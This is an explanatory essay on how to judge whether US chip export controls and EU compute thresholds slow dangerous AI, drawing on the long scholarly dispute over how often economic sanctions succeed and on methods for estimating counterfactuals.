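# How to tell whether chip controls and compute thresholds slow dangerous AI

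## What these measures are meant to do, and what an evaluation must show

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models on large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is usually called compute. Since 2022, governments have regulated compute in two main ways. The United States uses chip controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The European Union uses a compute threshold, a set amount of compute above which a company training a model takes on extra duties. Supporters hope these measures will reduce the danger from advanced AI, chiefly its use in weapons, cyberattacks and repression, and the loss of human control over a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

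Whether a measure worked depends on what it was meant to do and what would have happened without it, so a record of what happened after a government adopted it is not enough to judge it by.

### Why governments regulate compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as a computer works through data. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it would take about 53,000 A100s running at top speed for a week, or about 4,400 for twelve weeks. In practice it would take more, because chips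 seldom reach their top speed.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, few firms make it. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods that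 exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59.

The other ingredients of AI do much worse on these counts. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to count, and civil liberties rightly limit how a government may track them.

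A satellite image can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a small, specialised model might be dangerous while needing little compute. Regulating AI through compute also assumes, as Belfield openly states, that models will keep improving reliably as developers train them with more compute and data. He writes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if that relationship failed, or if better algorithms made large clusters unnecessary. The same is true of the case for existing chip controls and thresholds.

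### Two instruments

A government that imposes chip controls (the sender, in sanctions research) tries to keep chips from a country or company (the target), whatever the target's policy. This is denial, as distinct from coercion, which aims to change the target's policy. If a control works, the target has less computing power for building AI.

Compute thresholds impose duties on developers within a law's jurisdiction without restricting their access to chips. A company that trains a model above the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, a 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

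Regulators are worried about harm, but they set thresholds in FLOP mostly because they can apply them early. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, whereas a test of dangerous abilities requires a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using thresholds as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, and they advise against using compute alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why compute alone is not enough. A model's capabilities are already an imperfect guide to its risks, and compute is an even less direct one.

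A compute threshold does not slow AI development by itself, since a developer that passes 10^25 FLOP may continue training. It causes delay only if the duties it triggers take time, or if a test finds something alarming and the company or a regulator acts on it. Some proposals would give thresholds more force. Belfield describes a path on which regulators might eventually have to approve the largest training runs in advance, and countries without certified oversight could not import advanced chips. This would combine the two measures by making access to chips depend on accepting oversight.

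### From a rule to a danger

Between the text of a chip rule and a safer world lie several steps, and each can fail separately.

| Link | What has to happen | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The government covers the chips that matter and enforces the rule | A manufacturer designs a chip that falls just under the limit |
| Chips obtained | The target gets fewer or worse chips than it otherwise would | Intermediaries pass chips on to a prohibited buyer (diversion) |
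| Usable compute | The target's developers can do less computing, wherever the chips are | They rent chips in another country over a network (remote access) |
| Model capability | Their models are less capable than they otherwise would be | They find more efficient algorithms, or train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation) |
| Dangerous use or loss of control | Fewer people misuse AI, or fewer systems escape control | Someone steals or downloads a capable model built elsewhere |

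Suppose a government bans the sale of an advanced chip to a neighbouring country, and its customs officers stop every shipment. A company in the neighbouring country then rents the same chips from a data centre in a third country and trains the model it had planned. The customs officers would be right to report complete success, because no banned chips entered the country. But the ban did not reduce the compute the company could use, so it did not change the model or what anyone did with it.

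Much of the disagreement about these policies comes from people measuring their effects at different stages. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), for instance, separately assesses the controls' effects on China's ability to make chips, the quality of its models and its share of the world market for AI infrastructure. Two readers who each cared about a different one of these effects could reach different verdicts.

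Some links are also easier for outsiders to observe than others. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip controls depend on abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping a restricted company from renting compute or combining many weaker chips. Officials who lack these abilities may know exactly what a rule says but have only a rough idea of how much compute its target can use.

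Compute thresholds apply at a later stage than chip controls. A regulator uses the amount of compute in a training run as a sign of the model's likely capability, then tries to reduce the risk of dangerous use or loss of control. For a threshold to reduce danger, the developer has to disclose the run, tests of the model have to be good enough to find a real problem, and somebody has to act on the result.

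### What counts as an effect

The effect of a measure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every claim that a control worked or failed depends on an estimate of it, even if the estimate is unstated.

AI Frontiers asks how much progress China would have made in chips without export controls. It answers with an imagined history in which SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, receives an advanced ASML machine in 2019 that the Dutch government in fact blocked. SMIC then buys more of the machines, the Chinese government adds public money, and Western competitors invest less because they expect lower profits. Each step is a judgement about how firms and officials would have behaved, and a critic could accept the first delivery but doubt everything after it.

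The simplest estimate is a before-and-after comparison, which uses the situation before the measure as the counterfactual. This works poorly for anything that is growing quickly. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. With growth that fast, a target's compute could rise every year even under a control that severely limited it, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the control had failed.

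A comparison group helps. This is a set of countries, companies or products that resembles the affected ones but to which the measure does not apply. Take two countries that each have 100 units of compute. A control falls on one of them, and two years later it has 180 units, while the other has 250. The affected country gained 80 units and the unaffected country gained 150. Subtracting the second change from the first gives the estimate known as difference-in-differences:

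(180 − 100) − (250 − 100) = −70

By this estimate, the control left the target with 70 fewer units of compute than it would otherwise have had, even though its compute nearly doubled. The method is useful because the subtraction removes fixed differences between the two countries, along with the effect of anything that changed both by the same amount, such as a worldwide fall in chip prices.

This comparison assumes that both countries would have changed by the same amount without the control, which no data can prove. The result also depends on whether the comparison uses amounts or growth rates. If the unaffected country had started with 400 units and reached 1,000, it would still have grown to two and a half times its starting level, but the subtraction would now give 80 − 600, a loss of 520 units. That implies that the target would have grown to seven times its starting level without the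 control. Growth rates usually make more sense for quantities that multiply, and using them here brings the estimated loss back to 70 units.

If a manufacturer sells to the comparison country the chips it can no longer sell to the target, the comparison exaggerates the target's loss, because the control raises one country's figure while lowering the other's. If buyers in the target country hear of the rule in advance and stockpile chips, the "before" figure is too high. No country outside the controls has an AI industry similar to China's in size and ambition, so any comparison group for China will be imperfect.

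Evaluating a compute threshold also requires a counterfactual. Every developer above the threshold may comply fully by filing its reports and running its tests, but if they would have run the same tests voluntarily, the law has had no effect on testing. Models just below the threshold are the natural comparison group, although a developer may keep a model there on purpose, which makes the comparison less reliable.

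### The goals that officials and advocates have stated

Supporters have cited at least four goals for these measures, and a measure can meet one but not another. An evaluator who chooses the goal after seeing the results will nearly always find one that the measure has met.

The official reason for the US controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, began the current regime with its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. In it, the Bureau described China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance, and said that it meant to restrict access for those purposes. An evaluation against that aim must show whether weapons laboratories, armed forces and security services did less of this than they would have without the controls. National totals are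 a poor measure of this, because a government short of chips can still supply its military first. The Bureau nonetheless wrote a broad rule because, it said, China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell who will end up using a given item.

The newest rule has the same ultimate purpose but a wider immediate one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to hinder companies from countries of concern in training any advanced model, on the reasoning that such models could support military and intelligence work. It exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. An evaluator would have to examine model training across a whole industry and, separately, whether less capable commercial models lead to a weaker military.

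A second goal is a longer American lead. Earlier policy had sought to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks before the 2022 rule took effect, Jake Sullivan, then US national security advisor, said the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The natural measure is the capability lag, the time between one group's model reaching a level of performance and another group's matching it. Because the goal specifies no figure, a lag of either three months or three years could count as success. To judge whether the controls worked, an evaluation must compare the observed lag with the one that would have existed without them. Official statements often combine this goal with the military one. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of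 July 2025, in a passage that Just Security quotes, calls denial of advanced compute "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security".

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that if democracies lead in AI, they would have a chance to make transformative AI safe and consistent with liberal values. A race led by authoritarian states, which they say are more likely to hide failures, would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument for having a lead in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States and China are nearly level, it is rational for both to keep pushing ahead, and almost nothing will stop them. In a later essay, he grouped chip controls with transparency laws as measures that keep options open until the risks become clearer. Anthropic competes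 with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

The goal in this case is time for safety work, which is the hardest goal to test. The evaluator has to find out whether the controls lengthened the American lead and whether the leading developers used the extra time for safety, for instance by postponing a release to finish testing or by moving researchers and compute to safety work. If they used all of it to build stronger models faster, the longer lead would not have improved safety.

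The main purpose of compute thresholds is oversight of large developers. Belfield notes that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability so far) when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. He wants governments to know of every such training run on their territory, and wants someone to have assessed its risks. Heim and Koessler add that thresholds should make companies invest properly in understanding what they are building. A law could achieve all of this without delaying a single model, so an evaluation must show whether regulators learned things they would not otherwise have known, early enough to act on them. One difficulty is that regulators get their information from the companies they supervise. Ansari found that neither the EU law nor the revoked American order set up an independent technical way to check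 the compute figures that developers report.

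## The dispute over how often sanctions succeed

Chip controls and compute thresholds are only a few years old, but scholars have argued for decades over whether economic sanctions work. An economic sanction is an actual or threatened cut in trade or finance that one government uses to win a political concession from another. In 1990, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published a catalogue of 115 cases since 1914 and counted about a third as successes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reexamined those successes and accepted only five.

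Part of that gap comes from disagreements about the history, but more of it comes from disagreements about what the sanctions were for and how much credit they deserve when other things were happening at the same time. Anyone judging chip controls must answer the same two questions.

### How the scoring works

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the third edition of the catalogue, give each case two marks from 1 to 4. The first mark is for the policy result. A 1 means that the sender failed, a 2 that the outcome was unclear but possibly positive, a 3 that the sender achieved part of what it wanted, and a 4 that it achieved most or all of it. The second mark is for what the sanctions contributed to that result: 1 is a negative contribution, 2 little or none, 3 substantial and 4 decisive. Multiplying the marks gives the score:

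success score = policy result × contribution of sanctions

A case counts as a success if its score is 9 or more. Only four of the sixteen possible pairs of marks reach 9 (3 × 3, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 and 4 × 4), so both marks must be at least 3. If a sender got everything it wanted but the sanctions' contribution was marked 2, the score is 8 and the case is a failure. The classification can therefore depend on whether the contribution was a 2 or a 3, which is often the hardest thing to judge.

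In the Suez crisis of November 1956, for example, Britain and France invaded Egypt, which had taken control of the Suez Canal. To get them out, the United States threatened to cause a crisis in the British currency by denying Britain credit. Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire almost at once and later withdrew. Nobody disputes the score of 4 out of 4 for the policy result. Hufbauer and colleagues score the sanctions' contribution to that result at 3 out of 4.

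Pape thinks fear of the Soviet Union caused the retreat. On 5 November Moscow sent Britain and France letters that hinted at a rocket attack, and both countries accepted a ceasefire the next day. On 7 November Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, explained his decision to President Eisenhower in a secret telegram. He wrote of the danger of a major war and did not mention American economic pressure. Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, famously claimed that Britain had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week, but Pape found a loss of $85 million in Treasury records. The United States did block Britain's access to money from the International Monetary Fund, but only later that month, when the main crisis was over.

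Someone who finds this persuasive would lower the contribution from 3 to 2 and leave everything else alone:

4 × 3 = 12, a success

4 × 2 = 8, a failure

The evidence is good but not conclusive. Eden may not have wanted to tell the American president that American pressure had worked, so his omission is weaker evidence than Pape suggests.

Hufbauer and colleagues have made a change of this kind. In 1948 India imposed sanctions on Hyderabad, a state inside its borders that refused to join it, and then sent in 24,000 troops, who won in four days. The 1990 edition counted this as a success for sanctions, which required a contribution score of at least 3. The 2007 edition gives it a policy result of 4 and a contribution of 2, and the product, 8, is too low for a success. The same edition has two entries for the end of apartheid in South Africa, each with a policy result of 4. The sanctions that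 the United Nations began in 1962 get a 2 for contribution and count as a failure, while those that the United States and the British Commonwealth added in 1985 get a 3 and count as a success.

### Why Pape accepted only five

Pape counted sanctions as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the concession came after sanctions were threatened or used, and no other explanation for it was more credible. The table sorts the 40 claimed successes by his verdicts. Its last column shows how many still count as successes in the 2007 edition on at least one of the sender's goals.

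| Verdict in 1997 | Cases | Example | Still successes in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Britain against Argentina, 1982: British troops retook the Falkland Islands | 17 |
| No real concession | 8 | Arab League against the United States and the Netherlands, 1973: neither changed its policy towards Israel | 7 |
| Commercial dispute | 6 | United States against Chile, 1965: the quarrel was over the price of copper | 5 |
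| Impossible to tell | 3 | South Africa against Lesotho, 1982: economic and military pressure were each enough | 3 |
| Success | 5 | United States and Canada against South Korea, 1975: South Korea cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant | 5 |

The largest group, where force decided the outcome, contains six military victories, seven cases in which a military threat made the target give way, and five foreign-sponsored coups or assassinations. Pape reasons that if a target holds out until an army defeats it, sanctions have not persuaded it. When a target faced both sanctions and military threats, he looks at the timing. If it resisted sanctions for years and yielded soon after a military threat, it was probably responding to the threat.

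Rhodesia is his most important example. Its white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965 and gave up power in 1979, after fourteen years of sanctions. Many people credited the sanctions, but the economy shrank by 5 per cent in the first year and then grew by almost 8 per cent a year from 1967 to 1974. The guerrillas fighting the government with Soviet and Chinese help grew from fewer than 100 in the early 1970s to 50,000 by late 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues still score the case 12.

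Some of Pape's objections are harder to answer than others. When Greek troops invaded Bulgaria in 1925, the League of Nations considered sanctions but chose a show of naval force instead. The 2007 edition gives this case 16, the highest possible score. Its definition of sanctions includes threats, but it is hard to see how sanctions the League had discussed and rejected could have been decisive. It also gives 16 to US pressure on India to change its farming policy in 1965, although Pape says India had already decided on the change.

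Most of the gap between Pape's figure and the original 34 per cent comes from how he treats force. The commercial disputes matter much less. Pape says that even with all six back in the catalogue, he could find no more than nine successes among the 40. The choice of which cases to include in the total also makes little difference. Five successes out of 115 is 4 per cent, and five out of 85 is 6 per cent after Pape removes 30 entries that he considers duplicates or not really sanctions.

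He also checked the catalogue's successes for false ones but did not check its failures for missed successes, so his review could lower the success rate but could hardly raise it.

Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had misunderstood the study's purpose. She said that she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions contributed to the outcomes senders wanted, but Pape had criticised them as if they had claimed that sanctions caused those outcomes. Pape stood by his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

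Elliott's description fits the scoring rule, under which a 3 for contribution is enough. But Pape had a reason to require more than a contribution. In December 1990, with Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait, Hufbauer and Schott recommended sanctions instead of war. They told Congress that sanctions would probably make Iraq withdraw, though perhaps only after a year or two. A past case that ended in an invasion doesn't support choosing sanctions over war, however much the sanctions weakened the defenders. The same case is useful evidence for a government that has already decided to fight and is considering a blockade as well, so the two success rates are not interchangeable.

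More data did not settle the dispute, because the success rate depends on what counts as success and how cases with no recorded outcome are treated. *Sanctions Effectiveness*, a set of university course notes, reproduces rates from a later collection of 1,412 cases by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), which includes sanctions that were threatened but never imposed. The rate is 27 per cent if success means that the target gave in at least partly and cases with no recorded outcome count as failures. It rises to 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases with no recorded outcome are excluded.

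Statistical studies of why sanctions succeed also disagree. Van Bergeijk (2019), in *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?*, reports on 36 studies that tested whether sanctions work better when the sender and target trade more with each other. The early studies found that they do, but later ones found strong effects in both directions. Van Bergeijk attributes this partly to reliance on a few datasets, whose compilers often recode cases when they update them.

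### When a cost counts as a success

Hufbauer and Pape both end up classing each case as either a success or a failure. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, thinks that success comes in degrees. He would ask how far a sanction achieved the sender's goals, what it cost the sender and the target, and how much each side had at stake, since a small concession on a vital matter may be a bigger achievement than a complete one on something trivial.

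The war over Kuwait shows the difference this makes. The sanctions that began in August 1990 did not get Iraq to withdraw, and Hufbauer and colleagues score them 1 × 2 = 2 for the period before the fighting. Baldwin credits them with cutting off Iraq's oil income, giving the United States something to do while it moved its army into place, and letting it show resolve without looking reckless, which helped it assemble a coalition.

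Baldwin also separates the question of whether sanctions work from the question of whether a government should use them. The second depends on the alternatives. Suppose that success in some dispute is worth 100 to the sender. War has a 60 per cent chance of success and costs 70, while sanctions have a 20 per cent chance and cost 5. The expected gains are:

war: 0.6 × 100 − 70 = −10

sanctions: 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15

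In this example, sanctions fail four times out of five and are still the better choice. A low success rate is therefore not an argument against sanctions unless someone shows that another option would do better. Baldwin complains that very few studies make this comparison.

Baldwin's most disputed claim is that imposing a cost on the target is itself a kind of success. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which your enemy buys a bullet and you buy an expensive bulletproof vest. The bullet will never hurt you, but your enemy has made you spend a lot of money for the price of a bullet. Pape objects that on this view sanctions can never fail. He quotes Baldwin's earlier book *Economic Statecraft* (1985), which says that to impose costs on a target for refusing is "to be at least partially successful". The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution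 After the Cold War* (2000) says that book is often cited as the leading revisionist work on the subject.

Pape is right about that sentence. Nearly every enforced sanction costs the target something, so if any cost counts as a partial success, almost no enforced sanction can fail completely. That standard can't show how well a policy worked.

He is wrong if he means that costs can never count. Schelling's own example allows for failure, because your enemy has wasted his money if the vest is cheap. The idea works if the evaluator compares the cost to the target with either the cost to the sender or an amount chosen beforehand. Baldwin's fuller account includes the sender's costs and the alternatives, so a sanction can do badly by that standard. An evaluator goes wrong by looking first for a change of policy and, on finding none, pointing to the target's losses instead.

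Economic damage is also a poor sign that a target is about to give in. In Pape's recoded data, eight targets lost at least 4.6 per cent of their national income, and he counts only one of those cases as a clear success. Iraq lost 48 per cent after 1990 and held out for years. Hufbauer agrees. In his 2014 essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, he refuses to measure success by economic damage and calls the sanctions then in force against Iran and Russia marginal failures, though they had seriously damaged both economies.

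Chip controls can raise a company's costs without reducing its compute. Suppose that a control doubles the price a company must pay for chips, because it now has to buy them from smugglers. A company with plenty of cash pays $2 billion instead of $1 billion, gets the same chips and trains the same model. A company that has only $1 billion to spend gets half as many chips, so it has less compute.

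### Coercing, constraining and signalling

Later researchers addressed part of this dispute by judging each sanction against its purpose. The political scientist Francesco Giumelli distinguished sanctions that coerce, constrain and signal, and the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars, applied the same division to United Nations sanctions on particular people, organisations and goods. Constraining, like denial, means making something harder for the target to do. Signalling means telling the target or onlookers that the target has broken a norm.

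The Consortium judged UN sanctions effective at coercing in about one episode in ten. The figure was a little over one in four for constraining and for signalling. Counting only changes in behaviour would therefore have missed many cases in which sanctions constrained the target. But the success rate for constraining is still too low to assume that a measure constrains its target just because it is meant to.

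The Hufbauer catalogue has no comparable figures because it sorts cases by the sender's goal, not by how the sanctions were supposed to achieve it. The totals below combine Hufbauer's separate figures for 1914 to 1969 and 1970 to 2014.

| Sender's goal | Successes | All episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 23 | 46 | 50% |
| A change of government, or democracy | 29 | 90 | 32% |
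| Weakening the target's military potential | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 10 | 36 | 28% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Weakening military potential looks like the closest category to chip controls, but its 31 per cent success rate is not the chance that such a control works. The category includes successful coercion of South Korea and Taiwan, which changed their plans under American pressure over nuclear technology in the 1970s. It also includes the long Western effort to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, which was mostly denial and scores 3 × 2 = 6, a failure. Hufbauer and colleagues generally leave out export controls whose main purpose is to keep weapons and related goods from a target, and they do not try to say how often such controls block those goods. Their success rates therefore cannot predict whether a chip control will block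 chips.

A measure with two purposes can also be judged differently on each. Britain blockaded Germany throughout the First World War, both to weaken its army and to make its people suffer until they demanded peace. Pape thinks the blockade succeeded at the first, because it helped defeat Germany militarily, but failed at the second, because hunger at home did not make the German government give in.

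### Judging a measure of denial

The US chip controls fit what Pape calls a strategic embargo, which keeps particular critical goods from an adversary to prevent or delay improvements in its military power. He does not count such an embargo as a sanction, because the sender is not offering to lift it in return for a concession. His finding that sanctions almost never work is about coercion, so it is not evidence that chip controls fail.

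A chip control can therefore succeed even if the Chinese government keeps all its plans for military AI. Belfield, however, proposes making chip imports conditional on accepting oversight. If a country refused that condition, the refusal would count as a failure of coercion, even if the country went without the chips.

An evaluator also has to measure denial differently from pressure. Pape would judge a sanction's pressure by how much national income the target loses. He considers embargoes part of a broader strategy, economic warfare, which he would judge by the change in the target's military production. For a chip control, the nearest equivalent is the change in how much compute the target can use.

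The second mark in the Hufbauer scoring, for how much the measure contributed to the result, is as necessary for denial as for coercion. If a target is badly short of chips because its own factories keep producing faulty ones, the result deserves a 4 from the sender's point of view. Whether the control deserves a 2 or a 3 depends on why the factories did badly, and in particular on whether they lacked machines that the sender had refused to sell. The Suez case poses the same problem of working out what caused the result.

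Whether sanctions appear to succeed also depends on when they are judged. Van Bergeijk wants researchers to follow the effects in one country over time instead of coding whole episodes as successes or failures. When he and Sajjad Dizaji did this for Iran, they found that the loss of oil and gas income created pressure towards a more democratic system for about two years. After six or seven years the effect had reversed, because the economy had adapted. A target of chip controls can also adapt, so evaluators might reach different conclusions after two years and after seven.

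Finally, the evaluator has to specify the alternative to the control. Baldwin's example is the partial grain embargo that the United States imposed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The United States had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons of grain in 1980, so doing nothing, which critics said would have been better, would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record. Likewise, the case for a chip control depends on how many chips the sender's companies would have sold the target without it, and how good those chips would have been.

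## Unseen cases and missing comparisons in sanctions research

The catalogue that Hufbauer and Pape argued over consists almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed, and leaves out nearly all the disputes in which the target gave in to the threat alone. This creates a selection effect, because the cases researchers observe differ systematically from those they don't. For the cases in the catalogue, nobody observed how the target would have fared without sanctions. Researchers have worked on both problems for more than twenty years and have made more progress on the missing cases than on the missing comparison.

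### Targets that give in early

If a government would rather concede than live under sanctions, and it believes the threat, it has no reason to wait for the damage before conceding. Sanctions therefore tend to fall on stubborn governments, along with some that thought the sender was bluffing.

Suppose that a sender makes 100 threats, and 40 targets give in before it does anything more. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of them give in later. The success rate depends on which cases go into the denominator:

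imposed sanctions only: 15 / 60 = 25%

all threats: (40 + 15) / 100 = 55%

The 25 per cent figure is useful to a government deciding whether to carry out a threat that has just failed, while the 55 per cent figure describes the whole policy of making threats and acting on them. A government that stopped imposing sanctions because of the lower figure might soon find that its threats no longer worked either.

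In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for evidence of this effect. Threats over security are hard to find, because a target doesn't want to be seen giving in and a sender may want to spare an ally embarrassment. Only five of the 116 Hufbauer cases he examined ended at the threat stage. He therefore turned to American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where the law requires officials to make threats formally. Other scholars had already compiled 195 of these disputes, counting a success only if the target made a significant change and carried it out.

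| Subject of dispute | Ended at the threat | Success rate | Sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

This comparison overstates how well threats work, because the 135 disputes in the second column exclude every threat that failed and led to sanctions. By the same method, threats in the invented example would have a success rate of 100 per cent. If all 60 imposed sanctions followed a threat, then 90 of 195 threats worked on their own. That is 46 per cent, not much better than the 42 per cent for imposed sanctions. But Drezner is still right about the missing cases, because the target made a significant concession in 115 of the 195 disputes, or 59 per cent, and a study of imposed sanctions alone would have reported 42 per cent.

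Pape had argued that commercial disputes differ from security ones. Drezner replies that higher stakes would make sanctions fail more often overall but would not change the stage at which they succeed. That holds only if governments bargain the same way in security disputes as in commercial ones, which his data cannot test.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,412 cases compiled from newspapers and news digests. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. If negotiated settlements count as successes, there were 576 successes. Of these, 262 (45 per cent) came before any sanction took effect, so a catalogue of imposed sanctions would omit them.

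Even this dataset leaves out governments that comply because they know the law. The United States has a standing threat to sanction any country that sponsors terrorists or explodes a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues count such a threat only when a country violates the law, since otherwise nearly every country would count as a success. That is sensible, but it excludes any government that quietly dropped a nuclear programme for fear of sanctions. Adding 50 such governments to the invented example would raise the success rate from 55 to 70 per cent. Some failures may also be unseen because, as Drezner points out, a country may not threaten sanctions if it expects the threat to fail.

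A sender with convincing threats can look bad at imposing sanctions, because easier targets give in to the threat and only the hardest remain. *Understanding economic sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) reports that American threats succeed more often than European ones, but that the European Union does better with the sanctions it imposes. This selection effect may explain the difference, but sanctions by many countries together may also do more damage.

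### A statistical correction

Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, tried to correct for selection without a list of threats. He took all the countries that the United States could have sanctioned in each year after the Second World War and estimated two equations together. In simplified form, they are:

the United States imposes sanctions if a + u > 0

the sanctions succeed if b + v > 0

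Here a and b stand for measured influences, such as trade with the United States and the target's political system, and u and v stand for everything unmeasured. Researchers see the second outcome only in countries that the United States sanctioned. If u and v are unrelated, researchers can study those countries alone without bias. Nooruddin estimated a correlation of −0.85 between u and v, so the unmeasured factors that attracted American sanctions, of which stubbornness may well be one, also made the sanctions more likely to fail. Correcting for this correlation halved the estimated effect of economic costs on success.

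The correlation is strong, but it does not show that threats had removed the easy cases. Drezner objects that the model has no threat stage, so a country that gave in to an American threat looks the same as one that never had a dispute with the United States. Nooruddin also treats each year of a sanction as a separate observation and allows success only in the last one. The embargo on Cuba therefore adds a failure for every year it continues, so a few very long cases can strongly influence the result.

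### Why threats might work

The usual explanation for successful threats is bargaining, in which each government weighs what the other stands to lose. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested it on 625 threats from the dataset. The target gave in to 134 of them, or 21 per cent. Senders then imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining disputes, and 93 of those, or 33 per cent, worked. Whether threats did better than sanctions depends on which threats are counted. Across all 625, they did worse. Drezner, who found that threats did better, counted only disputes that ended at the threat. There were 340 of those here, and the target gave in to 39 per cent of them.

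Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats over military and territorial questions did worse than other threats, although bargaining theory predicts that targets will take a threat more seriously when the issue matters more to the sender. They also found that senders were more likely to impose sanctions that were very damaging. The theory predicts that senders will hesitate to do so, because a target that has defied such a threat has shown that it is tough. The measures were crude, since coders judged costs from newspapers and history books, and security disputes matter more to targets as well as to senders. Still, Morgan and Kobayashi tried several versions of the test and found almost no support for the theory in any of them.

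Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that researchers have paid too little attention to companies. A government imposes a sanction by ordering companies to stop trading, and those companies may look for a loophole, break the law or find new partners. If a sanction cancels trade worth $3 million a year, the target does not necessarily lose $3 million every year. It may instead pay once to rearrange its business, after which it has little to gain by conceding. This would explain why a threat can work when the sanction itself does not. A target might also hold out for a while to see whether the sender enforces the law. Morgan and Kobayashi did not test this idea, which they offer as a direction for research, but it fits chip controls better than a model of bargaining between governments does. Smugglers, cloud companies and chip designers can all change how much compute a target has, whatever the two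 governments intend.

### Building a comparison country

One way to estimate the counterfactual, synthetic control, builds a comparison country as a weighted average of several real ones. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the researcher chooses them so that the average matches the target closely before the sanctions. The effect in any later year is the gap between the two:

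effect = target − (w₁ × country 1 + w₂ × country 2 + …)

Suppose a target's national income was 100 and then 110 in the two years before sanctions. Country A's was 80 and then 90, and country B's was 120 and then 130. Half of A plus half of B matches the target in both years. After the sanctions, A reaches 100 and B reaches 140, so the combined "synthetic" country reaches 120. If the target reaches only 102, the estimated loss is 18, or 15 per cent.

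Researchers have often applied this method to Iran. Gharehgozli (2017), in *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran*, found that the sanctions in force from 2011 to 2014 reduced the country's real national income by more than 17 per cent, with the largest drop in 2012. *Who is afraid of sanctions?* puts the greatest loss at 19.1 per cent, four years after the sanctions of 2012. Zamani, in *Does The Trillion-Dollar Cost of Sanctions Matter for Iranian Economic Development?*, estimates an average loss of about 23 per cent and a total of $1.2 trillion between 2011 and 2022. All three find a large loss, though their figures need not match because they cover different periods.

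That agreement is only limited reassurance, because studies that share a method can share its errors. The method attributes the whole gap between Iran and its comparison countries to sanctions, so the estimate would also include the damage from any unrelated economic mistake the Iranian government made in 2011. Other oil exporters are natural comparisons, but they may have sold more oil because Iran sold less, which would exaggerate Iran's loss. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which ignoring the effects on outside countries biased estimates of lost trade by more than half.

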